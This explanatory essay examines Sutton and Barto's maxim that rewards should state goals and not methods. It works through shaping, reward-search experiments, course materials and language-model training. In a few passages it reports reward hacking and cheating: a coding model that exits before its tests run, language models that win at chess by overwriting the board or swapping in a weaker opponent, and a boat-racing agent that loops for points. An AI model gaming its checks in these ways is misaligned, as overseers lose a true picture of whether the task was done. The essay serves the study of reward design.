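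The walking robot receives a reward at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the distance covered, so they express the goal exactly if the designer wants distance. The robot doesn't have to walk to earn them, since crawling the same distance would earn the same total.

If the designer wants the robot to reach a particular place, forward motion is only a subgoal. Suppose the place is 10 meters ahead, the robot moves one meter per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight ahead takes the robot 9 meters into a dead end and earns a return of about 6.1. The only open path goes back 5 meters and then forward 15, which earns about 0.6, so the robot does better by walking into the dead end.

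Sutton and Barto follow the maxim closely in a longer version of the can-collecting example. The robot chooses whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge its battery. It earns +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. Recharging earns nothing, although it is an obvious subgoal. The robot has to learn the value of recharging from the cans it collects afterward and the rescues it avoids.

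The −3 penalty represents how much the owner minds a rescue. In the example, a rescued robot gets a full battery, so without the penalty, running out of power would be a convenient way to recharge.

A reward of −1 per step in a maze fits the maxim, but it works only if the designer cares about time and the exit is the only way for an episode to end. If the maze also had a pit that ended the episode, a robot 30 steps from the exit and 5 steps from the pit would get a higher return by falling into the pit (−5) than by reaching the exit (−30).

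### Can a reward for the result alone be wrong?

A designer can keep all task knowledge out of the reward and still fail to convey the goal. In Sutton and Barto's maze exercise, a robot that receives a reward of +1 for escaping shows no improvement. The reward concerns only the result, but it omits the designer's wish for a quick escape. The table compares this reward with the alternatives.

| Step on which the robot escapes | +1 for escaping, γ = 1 | +1 for escaping, γ = 0.9 | −1 per step, γ = 1 | −1 per step, γ = 0.9 |
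|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.387 | −10 | −6.51 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.006 | −50 | −9.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | almost 0 | −10,000 | −10.00 |

Only the first of these rewards makes all escapes equal, but the others are not equivalent to each other. With γ at 0.9, the penalty per step barely distinguishes an escape after 50 steps from one after 10,000. The rewards can also rank routes differently. If one route always takes 20 steps, and another takes 10 steps half the time and 40 steps the other half, the second is slower on average, at 25 steps, so an undiscounted penalty of −1 per step ranks the first higher. The discounted reward for escaping ranks the second higher, with an expected return of 0.20 against 0.14, because discounting gives much more weight to a very quick escape. A designer who wants the robot out "as soon as possible" still has to choose between these meanings.

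In two other exercises, Sutton and Barto ask what happens if a designer adds the same constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and changes nothing else. In a task with episodes, the agent collects the constant more times in longer episodes. Adding 2 to the maze robot's −1 per step would give it +1 for every step inside the maze, so without discounting it would do best never to leave.

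The same change would spoil the natural rewards for chess, which are +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent received an extra 0.05 for every move, a win in 20 moves would earn 1 + 1 = 2, and a loss in 60 moves would earn the same, −1 + 3 = 2. Any longer loss would earn more than the 20-move win, even though the constant contains no information about how to play.

### Why are designers tempted to reward subgoals?

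Section 17.4 begins with two requirements for a reward signal: it should capture the designer's goal and assess the agent's progress toward it. Rewarding a chess agent only at the end of the game fits awkwardly with the second requirement, because a long run of zeros gives no sign of progress.

Sutton and Barto consider the first requirement easy to meet when the goal is to solve a well-defined problem or score well in a game, but much harder for something like a household robot, which has to do many complex tasks skillfully. Even a simple goal can leave the agent with rewards so sparse that progress is hard or impossible to detect, and the agent may wander aimlessly for a long time. They note that the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky called this the "plateau problem" in 1961.

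Suppose an agent has to make ten choices in a row, each among four actions, and only one sequence earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random finds that sequence about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or about once in a million.

According to Sutton and Barto, designers in practice often arrive at a reward by informal trial and error. If the agent learns too slowly, learns the wrong thing or doesn't learn at all, they adjust the reward and try again. They judge the agent by what they actually want, which the reward is only an attempt to express. This gives some protection against the failure in the chess example, because a designer who watched the agent take pieces and lose would change the reward. But the designer has to notice the failure before it does damage.

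Designers may be tempted to reward subgoals when learning is slow. Sutton and Barto warn against this more strongly than they do in the chess example, saying that the agent "may end up not achieving the overall goal at all". They advise leaving the reward unchanged and giving the agent an initial guess at the value function instead.

### Is staged shaping consistent with the warning?

In the paragraph after the warning, Sutton and Barto recommend staged shaping as "particularly effective" against sparse reward, although it changes the reward as the agent learns. The agent can still find rewards at each stage because it has learned from the easier stage before.

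In the example with ten choices, the designer could at first reward the agent for getting the first choice right. Once it does so reliably, the designer rewards it only for getting the first two right, then the first three, and so on. With four actions to choose from, the agent needs about four attempts to find the right one for each new choice. All ten choices take about 40 attempts instead of a million, if the agent remembers what it has learned and needs only one success at each stage.

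Sutton and Barto had long known that shaping could work. In 1985, 13 years before the first edition of their textbook, they and Selfridge published a study that used it to teach a program to balance a pole. Their notes on psychology cite this study.

Shaping rewards the agent for subgoals early on but removes those rewards by the end, when an agent that pursues only the subgoals earns nothing. It is therefore consistent with Sutton and Barto's reason for the warning, which is that the agent might settle for the subgoals. In the earlier chess calculation, the policy that won less often earned more reward only while the bonus for each captured point exceeded 0.02. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero would make the policy that won more often earn more again.

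Shaping conflicts with the wording of Section 3.2, where Sutton and Barto say that the reward signal is not the place for prior knowledge about how to achieve the goal. A designer uses that kind of knowledge to choose the stages. However, the agent carries its policy and value function from one stage to the next, and Sutton and Barto recommend in a footnote that such knowledge go there. Shaping can be seen as a way of using temporary rewards to produce a good initial policy for the real task.

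Removing the bonus works only if the agent can still learn to behave differently. A chess agent that has nearly stopped exploring may keep taking every piece it can after the bonus is gone, because it rarely tries anything else. Its value estimates will also be too high at first, since they include bonuses it no longer receives.

The designer can avoid the conflict by changing the task instead of the reward. A chess agent that starts from positions close to checkmate can keep the natural rewards throughout.

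Sutton and Barto's examples of shaping are less strict than their description of it. The notes list Matarić's 1994 work, in which robots received rewards for picking up pucks and for approaching home. Those rewards were added to the one for delivering pucks and were not stages leading up to it. By the standards of Section 17.4, they look more like the supplementary rewards that Sutton and Barto warn against.

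### What if the designer doesn't know the right reward?

Sometimes a designer can't write down a suitable reward but can watch an expert do the task. The agent can then imitate the expert directly, or a program can infer a reward from the expert's behavior and use it to train the agent. In the second method, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program tries to work out what the expert wants to achieve from a demonstration of how to do the task. Sutton and Barto think one advantage may be that the agent could eventually outperform the expert.

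A program can't recover an expert's reward with certainty from the expert's behavior, because many different rewards fit the same behavior. For example, if every state earned the same reward in a task that never ends, every policy would be equally good, so that reward would fit anything the expert did. The method Sutton and Barto describe also requires knowledge of how the environment works, and the program must solve the whole task several times.

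Another option is to automate the designer's trial and error. A program generates possible rewards, trains an agent with each one and picks the best by scoring the results on a separate measure of what the designer wants, which the agent never receives directly. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) describes a search that creates new candidates from earlier ones, and reports that it found rewards that were better for learning than the task's natural one. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed a method that improves the reward while the agent is running.

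### When should the agent's goal differ from the designer's?

Experiments with automated searches led Sutton and Barto to conclude that an agent's goal "should not always be the same" as its designer's. This is their most important qualification of the maxim. Because an agent has limited learning time, computing power and information about its environment, it may be unable to achieve the designer's goal whatever its reward. Pursuing a different goal may bring it closer to the designer's.

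Their example from nature is food. People can't directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. Taste is an imperfect guide, and it can be harmful in surroundings unlike those of our ancestors, but it spares people from having to discover a healthy diet through risky experiments.

#### Hunger, thirst and closed boxes

In one of the main experiments, reported in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point each time it ate. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each simulated life lasted 75,000 steps, and the corners containing food and water varied from one life to the next.

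Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions based only on whether the agent was hungry or thirsty. The best gave the agent −0.05 per step when it was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 just after it had eaten. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04 when the agent was hungry, although the designer's goal was only for the agent to eat.

Avoiding thirst is a subgoal, like taking a piece in chess. Given enough time, an agent rewarded only for eating could learn to value water because water leads to food. But the agents also penalized for thirst ate more over their lives. All the reward functions that outperformed the best eating-only one included a penalty for thirst.

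However, only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 gave an advantage. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but made this so rewarding that the agent ate too little. Sutton and Barto had imagined this failure for the chess agent, and here it happened to agents that had learned from their rewards.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. A closed box always held food, except in one version where there was none for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In the version with the delay, the best of 54,000 reward functions penalized the agent slightly less for opening a box than for leaving it closed, at −0.01 per step instead of −0.05. The agent practiced opening boxes before there was any food, so it could eat at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared.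 An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, also reports that with other reward functions the agent kept both boxes open even more often than with the best one, but didn't take the time to eat.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains which subgoals are likely to merit their own reward. Evolution can build in a reward for something that was useful across many generations and environments, while an animal has to learn whatever varies. In the simulations, the agent always needed water, so it made sense to include thirst in the reward. The water's location changed from life to life, so the agent had to discover it. By this test, captures in chess are a poor candidate for a reward, because taking a piece helps in some positions and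 loses the game in others.

#### The bird and the worm

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied the limits themselves. In most of their experiments, a simulated bird searched for worms on a three-by-three grid. Each time the bird ate a worm, another appeared elsewhere. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. It sometimes needed to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. Sorg and colleagues compared a reward for eating alone with one that also included a bonus for variety:

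bonus = weight × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The part in brackets is 0 when c is 1, 0.5 when c is 2 and 0.99 when c is 100.

A bird that could not plan at all moved at random, so the bonus made no difference. The bonus also made no difference to a bird that could plan 8 or more steps ahead, because it could already act optimally with a reward for eating alone. Between these extremes, the bonus helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the bonus did at least as well as one without it that could plan two steps further ahead.

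The other three experiments with the bird tested different limits. In one, it couldn't see the worm until it reached it and didn't remember where it had already looked. In another, its sense of location failed in a dark room that spanned two squares. In the third, a fan blew it back when it tried the shortest route, and it could not represent the wind's effect. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

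| | Random movement | Reward only for eating | Best reward found | Agent without the limit, or best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Wind | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

When the worm was hidden, a bird with the designer's own goal as its reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. Singh and colleagues explain that it learned to expect worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and variety a weight of 0.989, so the bird got much more reward for doing something it had not done lately than for eating. With that reward, it ate about 12 times as many worms as a bird moving at random.

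The same reward also did best in shorter lives of 10,000 steps, though by a smaller margin. With it, the bird ate 409 worms on average, compared with 61 when moving randomly and 1 with the reward based on eating. Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have produced this improvement, because it would have left the best policy under the bird's faulty model unchanged.

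In both the dark-room and wind worlds, the best rewards penalized the bird for going where its predictions were often wrong, so it learned to take the long way around. Each reward also worked well in the other world. For example, the reward chosen for the dark room produced 0.0782 worms per step in the wind world, close to the 0.0806 from the reward chosen for that world.

The last experiment used a standard test problem in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer wanted it to do this in as few steps as possible, but at nearly every setting the arm learned faster with a reward of about −0.1 plus the height of its tip. Rewarding height, a measure of progress, is risky in principle because the line was at a height of 0.5, and an arm that could hold its tip at 0.3 would earn 0.2 per step for staying below it. Presumably the arm could not easily hold that position.

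#### What the experiments mean for the maxim

These results contradict the maxim as Sutton and Barto worded it. The designer wanted worms and got them by rewarding the bird mostly for something else. The results don't support adding a bonus on a hunch, though, because in each experiment the researchers tried many rewards and judged them by the designer's goal. Sutton and Barto conclude from this work that intuition is not always enough to find a good reward, and that small details can matter a great deal.

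The comparisons may also make changing the reward look better than it is. Sorg and colleagues wanted to compare their results with those of the best possible agent under the same limits, but finding that agent was impractical, so they used conventional agents. A designer might sometimes do better by improving the agent instead of the reward. When the worm was hidden, an agent that kept track of where it had looked ate about 50% more worms than the forgetful bird with its best reward.

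Sorg and colleagues expect the advantage of giving an agent a goal different from the designer's to disappear as the agent's limits do. Their results for planning 8 or more steps ahead fit this prediction. If the prediction is right, the maxim describes the best reward for an ideal agent, and designers of real agents have a reason to depart from it. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) later applied the same idea to groups of agents, again arguing that a different reward can make up for imperfect planning.

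Section 17.4 ends with another exception to the idea that reward comes only from the outside world. An agent may be one component of a robot or animal, so its reward can depend on things elsewhere in the same body, such as memories or a measure of how fast it is learning. Sutton and Barto had cut their remark about internal rewards from Section 3.2, but this passage again allows some rewards of that kind.

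### Unintended ways to earn reward

In Section 17.6, the last in the book, Sutton and Barto return to agents that find unexpected ways to obtain reward. They say that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning has probably seen this happen. Sometimes the agent has found a good new solution, but sometimes its behavior violates considerations that the designer never thought about.

They regard this as an old problem with any kind of optimization and illustrate it with two stories. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used Jacobs's tale in 1964 to warn about machines that give people what they ask for instead of what they should have asked for.

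The father's wish follows the maxim. He asks for a result and leaves the means open, but the means turn out to be what he would have objected to most. Keeping task knowledge out of the reward therefore protects a designer against one kind of error, but the designer must still make sure that the goal includes everything that matters along the way.

Sutton and Barto mention several precautions from engineering, such as adding constraints, optimizing for more than one objective and choosing policies that avoid large risks. They also warn that a designer who specifies a task through a reward can't know how well the agent will do the task until the agent has finished learning, and that the agent may cause harm while it learns. They consider careful reward design essential when an agent acts in the real world and people can't check its actions beforehand or easily interrupt it.

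In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model they were training on coding tasks found a bug that let it exit before all the tests had run. It could then get the reward without writing a working program.

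## How do courses and later texts teach the maxim?

University courses on reinforcement learning usually teach the reward hypothesis, and some use chess as an example, but most of the materials compared here leave out the maxim. Sutton and Barto changed it in their teaching slides. In a copy on a Bryn Mawr College website, a slide titled "Goals and Rewards" says goals should express "what we want to achieve, not how we want to achieve it".

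The slide applies the advice to the goal instead of the reward. In the book, the designer already has a goal and needs a reward that conveys it. On the slide, the goal itself must not include the "how". This is a stronger demand and harder to defend, because an owner may want a robot arm to move smoothly for its own sake, and that goal is partly about how the arm moves. The slides also leave out the chess example and the advice on where to put task knowledge, so students see the rule without the argument for it.

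On the same slide, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". This is close to their cautious 1998 wording and much weaker than the reward hypothesis. The slides use the first edition's notation, so they probably date from before Sutton and Barto added the hypothesis to the book.

Sutton and Barto add that an agent must be able to measure its success "frequently during its lifespan". A chess agent rewarded only for results meets this requirement if it plays thousands of games and wins some of them, but a robot that never completes its task by chance does not.

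### What courses keep and leave out

The University of Alberta, where Sutton is a professor, helped produce Coursera's *Fundamentals of Reinforcement Learning*. Marlos Machado uses the Coursera quizzes and assignments in his course at the university. In his slides for *Introduction to RL*, Machado quotes the reward hypothesis in full and explains why the agent's boundary marks the limit of its control. The slides include neither the maxim nor the chess example, but he assigns reading from the book's third chapter.

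One of Machado's examples is a maze with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the same kind of reward that Sutton and Barto removed from their list of maze examples. His maze has a mud puddle where the agent gets stuck with a probability of 0.9 at each step. Suppose the agent is in the mud, one move from the goal. Without discounting, its expected return is 1, the same as on dry ground, because it eventually gets out. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of being in the mud is V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9V, so V is about 0.53. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the mud only if the designer discounts later rewards.

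#### A student's notes on the online course

*Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022) contains his notes on the second week of the Coursera course. They include the natural rewards for chess and a summary of a guest lecture by Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University. Littman extended the proverb about teaching a man to fish. Giving the man a fish is like traditional programming, and teaching him to fish is like supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the designer gives him a need for fish and leaves him to work out how to get them, which is the maxim's idea in different words.

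Littman also compared a reward of +1 at the goal with a penalty of −1 per step, and warned that the penalty can cause trouble if the agent might get stuck and never arrive.

Bochman then made a suggestion that runs against the maxim. He argued that a designer should make it as easy as possible for an agent to see which actions earned a reward, drawing on his experience in advertising, where analysts struggle to decide which advertisement led to a purchase. For chess, he suggested intermediate rewards for things such as material advantage and control of the center. But he added that an agent rewarded for controlling the center might neglect the rest of the game. He proposed letting the agent observe such features and perhaps learn for itself how much they matter. He came close to Sutton and Barto's warning and to their preferred place for task knowledge, though his notes contain neither the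 maxim nor the footnote.

#### Edinburgh's breadcrumbs

In a March 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh, David Abel and Herrmann put numbers on the chess example. Abel also led the study of which tasks a Markov reward can express. The lecturers start with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then add "breadcrumbs": 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. On the next slide, they warn that these extra rewards can change the optimal behavior.

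A win and a loss differ by 2 in reward, so a queen worth 0.5 is a quarter of that gap. An agent would therefore accept a 25-percentage-point lower chance of winning to capture one more queen. For a pawn, it would accept a drop of 5 percentage points.

Abel and Herrmann recommend that students convert the bonuses into potential-based shaping, whereas following the maxim would mean removing them. Their optional reading includes Wiewiora's proof linking such shaping to initial value estimates, which would lead a student back to the advice in Sutton and Barto's footnote.

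#### A lecture built on Section 17.4

Michael Hahsler of Southern Methodist University based his lecture *Reward Engineering* on Section 17.4, where Sutton and Barto discuss the difficulty of designing rewards. He repeats their questions about how well a reward frames the goal and how well it assesses progress. He warns that supplementary rewards may hurt performance or lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent exploits a loophole in the reward. His slides come closest to the maxim where he lists the risk of building in wrong assumptions about the best behavior.

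Most of the lecture then teaches ways to add rewards. One is a small one-time reward for a milestone, such as picking up a key or opening a door. Hahsler describes this as a simplified version of potential-based shaping, but it lacks the later subtraction that keeps potential-based shaping from changing which behavior is best. The agent can't collect more by walking back and forth, because each reward is given only once, but the reward can still change the best route.

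For example, suppose the goal is 5 steps away and gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Going straight there gives a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A detour reaches a milestone on the fourth step and the goal on the ninth. If the milestone gives a reward of 0.4, the detour's return is 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.72. The agent will take the detour even if it could reach the goal without the milestone.

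Hahsler also advises scaling down potential-based rewards so that they don't overwrite the original reward. A designer needs this precaution for milestone rewards. With true potential-based shaping, a larger scale can disrupt learning but can't change which policies are best, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential.

He presents training on easier versions of the task as a related technique, and claims that it involves no reward hacking because the agent eventually trains on the original problem. This avoids loopholes that extra rewards might introduce, but any loophole in the original reward remains.

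#### An AI teacher that avoids hard lessons

Emma Brunskill ended her 2021 Stanford course with a lecture on choosing rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Reward* (Brunskill, 2021) describes a program that gives a student either easier addition problems or harder subtraction problems. The program earns +1 each time the student answers correctly and −1 each time the student answers wrongly. Brunskill asks her class what the program would learn to do and whether its designer would want that.

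Suppose the student answers 90% of addition problems correctly but only 20% of subtraction problems. The program then earns an average reward of 0.8 per addition problem and −0.6 per subtraction problem. Even if practice raised the student's success at subtraction to 90%, those problems would earn only 0.8, the same as addition, so the program never gains by teaching subtraction. The reward doesn't specify how to teach, but it measures correct answers when the designer wants learning.

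Brunskill also discusses a video service that used reinforcement learning to recommend videos. A program rewarded for people's future viewing may learn to change their tastes, whereas one trained to predict what they already like can only match those tastes. Leaving the "how" to the agent is riskier when the means include influencing people.

#### Comparing the materials

The table also includes *Goals and Rewards*, a set of online notes on Section 3.2. The notes keep the reward hypothesis, the chess warning, and the remark that an agent may define internal rewards for itself. Among the versions of the book compared earlier, only the drafts of 2014–15 and 2016 contain both the hypothesis and that remark, so the notes probably come from a draft. The notes omit the maxim, although it directly follows the chess example in the book.

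| Material | The maxim | Chess | Where to put task knowledge | Matters from Section 17.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto's slides | Yes, about goals | No | No | No |
| Machado | No | No | No | No |
| Bochman's notes | No | Yes, with his own warning about the center | Suggests features the agent can learn from | Sparse reward |
| Abel and Herrmann | No | Yes, with bonuses for captures | Only through the reading list | Inverse reinforcement learning |
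| Hahsler | No | Only as a type of problem | No | Most of them |
| Brunskill | No | No | No | Learning rewards from people |
| *Goals and Rewards* | No | Yes, with the warning about captures | No | No |

The short sentence that people now quote appears only in Sutton and Barto's own slides. The advice to put useful knowledge into the initial policy or value function has almost disappeared, so a student may think the only choices are a sparse reward and a bonus.

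Seven sets of materials are too few to show what most students learn. They also range from full lectures to private notes, and a lecturer may explain in class what the slides leave out.

Some teachers encourage frequent rewards more directly. A slide on good rewards from a University of Toronto course recommends dense rewards "when possible" because they make training easier and faster. Dense rewards often do speed up learning, but this advice doesn't address whether the agent is still learning the intended task.

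Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (December 2025 edition) has separate sections on reward hacking, sparse reward, shaping and intrinsic reward. In its opening diagram, the agent has an internal goal and computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with that goal. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment differently, placing this computation in the environment so that the agent can't simply reward itself. In Murphy's arrangement, a designer who wants to follow the maxim has to be careful about both the goal and the comparison.

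### The same advice for other reasons

Sutton and Barto argue for rewarding results because an agent rewarded for subgoals may reach them without reaching the goal. Other teachers argue for it because the designer may not know the best method.

In *Reward Hacking*, Mark Hasegawa-Johnson of the University of Illinois makes this point with AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Most observers considered one of its moves in the second game a mistake, but later analysis suggested that the move made a win by a very small margin much more likely. A designer who had rewarded moves that looked strong to experts would have discouraged that move.

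The example also shows why the designer's exact choice of which result to reward matters. If one move gives a 95% chance of winning by a single point and another gives an 80% chance of winning by 20, a program rewarded only for winning chooses the first. A program rewarded for its margin may choose the second, although a large win counts no more than a small one in the match.

AlphaGo started with human knowledge, learning to imitate moves from recorded games, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Sutton and Barto recommend this approach in their footnote, with human knowledge in the initial policy, where learning can correct it.

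Hasegawa-Johnson's own rule for choosing a measure is weaker than the maxim. He advises making sure the measure is a direct cause of the goal. Captures in chess would often pass this test, since winning material helps to win games. He also advises watching the real goal closely and checking the results often, which gives the designer a chance to notice when captures are not leading to wins.

One of his cases shows what can happen when people specify only the result. In 2025, researchers told several language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a very strong program. Some cheated by running a second copy of Stockfish for advice, replacing their opponent with a weaker version or overwriting the board. The instruction was a prompt, not a reward used in training, so the experiment doesn't test the maxim directly. But it does show that Sutton and Barto's example depends on an assumption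 that the rules of chess are part of the environment and the agent can only make legal moves. An agent that can edit the board can win in ways the designer didn't intend.

Todd Gureckis, a cognitive scientist, gives a more practical reason in a draft textbook chapter, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*. He says that evaluating a result is usually easier than knowing the correct action, which is similar to Barto's point about the film critic. For example, a designer can reward a tidying robot by counting the objects it has put away.

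His next example shows that even a simple reward is easy to get wrong. He suggests keeping a robot's battery from running out with a reward "inversely proportional to the battery reading". Taken literally, this gives the highest reward when the battery is nearly empty. He presumably meant the opposite, and the chapter carries a warning that it may contain errors. Even the corrected version would reward a subgoal, and if the reward for a full battery were large enough, the robot might never leave its charger.

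Neither Hasegawa-Johnson's explanation nor Gureckis's depends on Sutton and Barto's sentence. The idea that reward should not dictate the method is common in the field, so a teacher who expresses it may not have taken it from their book.

### How do designers write rewards in practice?

Many standard test problems reward more than the result. The online textbook chapter walkinglabs' *Reward Functions* gives the formulas for several simulated robots that researchers use to compare learning methods. A four-legged robot known as Ant has this reward at each step, apart from a small penalty for collisions:

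reward = forward speed + 1 − 0.5 × (sum of the squared motor commands)

The +1 is for staying in a healthy position. If the robot uses its eight motors at half power, the squared commands add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the penalty is 1. At a forward speed of 1, it earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for standing still. A robot that had to work this hard to move would need to go faster than 1 to earn more by walking than by standing still.

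As with the robot arm's penalty for jerky motion, whether this breaks the maxim depends on whether the owner wants to limit effort, perhaps to save on electricity or repairs.

walkinglabs warns that penalizing a two-legged robot called BipedalWalker for tilting its body can change the best policy. The formula in the chapter makes the penalty less harmful than this warning suggests. At each step, the reward includes the change in a score calculated from the robot's position and tilt. When the robot straightens up, it regains the points it lost by leaning, as in potential-based shaping. The points for moving forward don't cancel in this way because the robot finishes farther along, as the designer intended.

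The chapter also describes a real agent that behaved like the imaginary chess player. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the agent to win the race, but its reward came from points for hitting objects along the course. It learned to circle in one corner, hitting the same objects repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored far more than it would have by racing normally.

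Another approach is to begin with frequent rewards and later reward only success. walkinglabs reports that this produced higher final success rates on robot-arm tasks than using either kind of reward throughout. That would support Sutton and Barto's view that temporary rewards can help. But for this result walkinglabs cites a paper on a different topic, predicting what matters for a goal, so the result needs better support.

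#### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examines the rewards in published research on training cars with reinforcement learning. It cites Sutton and Barto's advice alongside a similar rule from Russell and Norvig. It also includes the part of Sutton and Barto's advice that most of the courses leave out, which is to put knowledge of good behavior in the initial policy or value function.

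They developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward without training an agent. One is for supplementary rewards that could change the best policy. Another compares the reward's ranking of different trips with the ranking people would give. They found flaws in nearly all the rewards they could check.

An invented example shows how the ranking check works. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 10 meters it drives and loses 50 points if it crashes. A car that drives 600 meters and then crashes earns 60 − 50 = 10, while a car that stays parked earns 0. The reward therefore ranks the crash above staying parked, which almost everyone would consider the wrong order. The designer can find this error by working out the totals by hand before any car drives.

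#### The limits of trial and error

Sutton and Barto note that designers often adjust a reward until the agent behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They ran computer experiments and watched experts design rewards for a version of the food-and-water world that Singh, Lewis and Barto had used.

They found that a reward can be *overfit* to a learning method, meaning it works well with that method and its settings but poorly with others. A designer who tests a reward with only one method may not notice. Overfitting is a problem for the maxim's critics as well as its followers, because a bonus that helps one agent may not help another.

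The experts also tended to judge how good each situation was separately, although the agent maximizes the total reward over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for a step spent eating, 0.5 for a step when the agent is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for a step when it is thirsty. The agent can earn more by never eating, which is not what the designer wants, even though each value seems sensible. If it stays beside the water for ten steps, it earns 5 points. If it eats once, spends four steps hungry but not thirsty, and is thirsty for the other five, it earns 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

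### Rewarding final answers from language models

Researchers now apply similar advice when they train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems. A program can check the final answer or run the code, so they can reward a correct result without judging the reasoning behind it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for its R1-Zero model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model received one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek chose not to score the model's work with a neural network because it had found that a model may learn to exploit such a network during large-scale training, and that retraining the network takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek also wanted the model to develop its own ways of solving problems instead of following human examples of reasoning.

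These reasons closely match the maxim, but they come from DeepSeek's experience with training and its hopes for what the model might discover, so they are better evidence that researchers reached the same view independently than that the textbook influenced them.

An experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, which walkinglabs describes, supports the concern about exploitation. Gao's team used a network with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment, trained smaller networks to imitate its scores, and then optimized language models against the smaller networks. The scores from the smaller networks kept rising, while those from the large network rose at first and then fell.

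#### Rewards for form

The format reward makes the answer easy for the checking program to find, and a model could earn that reward using any line of reasoning to solve the problem.

For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero often mixed languages. This slightly reduced performance on the problems, but people found the reasoning easier to read. Because DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning as well as correct answers, the language reward expresses part of the goal. It would break the maxim if correct answers were the only goal.

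#### Why the sparse reward can work

Rewarding only the final answer creates the usual problem of sparse reward. DeepSeek's training method, *group relative policy optimization*, generates several answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. walkinglabs gives the example of eight answers, three of them correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77, so training makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

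If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of eight. For a model that solves it once in ten attempts, the chance is about 57%.

The model's earlier training on text gives it an initial policy that already solves some problems, so the reward doesn't have to specify how to solve them. Although DeepSeek did not describe it this way, the method follows Sutton and Barto's footnote as well as their maxim.

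#### The case for rewarding steps

A correct final answer can come from a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, so some researchers score each step with a *process reward model*, a network trained to judge whether a step is right. walkinglabs cites a 2023 study by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, in which such a model picked correct solutions from many candidates more reliably than a model that judged only the final result. This shows that step scores are useful for choosing among finished solutions, but not that they are safe as rewards, because a model in training can learn to produce whatever scores well.

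*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It accepts that rewards for progress can speed up learning, but urges extra caution with frequent rewards because each added component gives the model something new to exploit. Sutton and Barto's warning about subgoals rests on similar reasoning, but concerns captured pieces rather than steps in an argument.

The paper also discusses a possible remedy. The value of a partial solution is normally the sum of the step rewards that follow. Researchers identified this sum as a main cause of the exploitation and greatly reduced the problem by using the lowest of those rewards instead.

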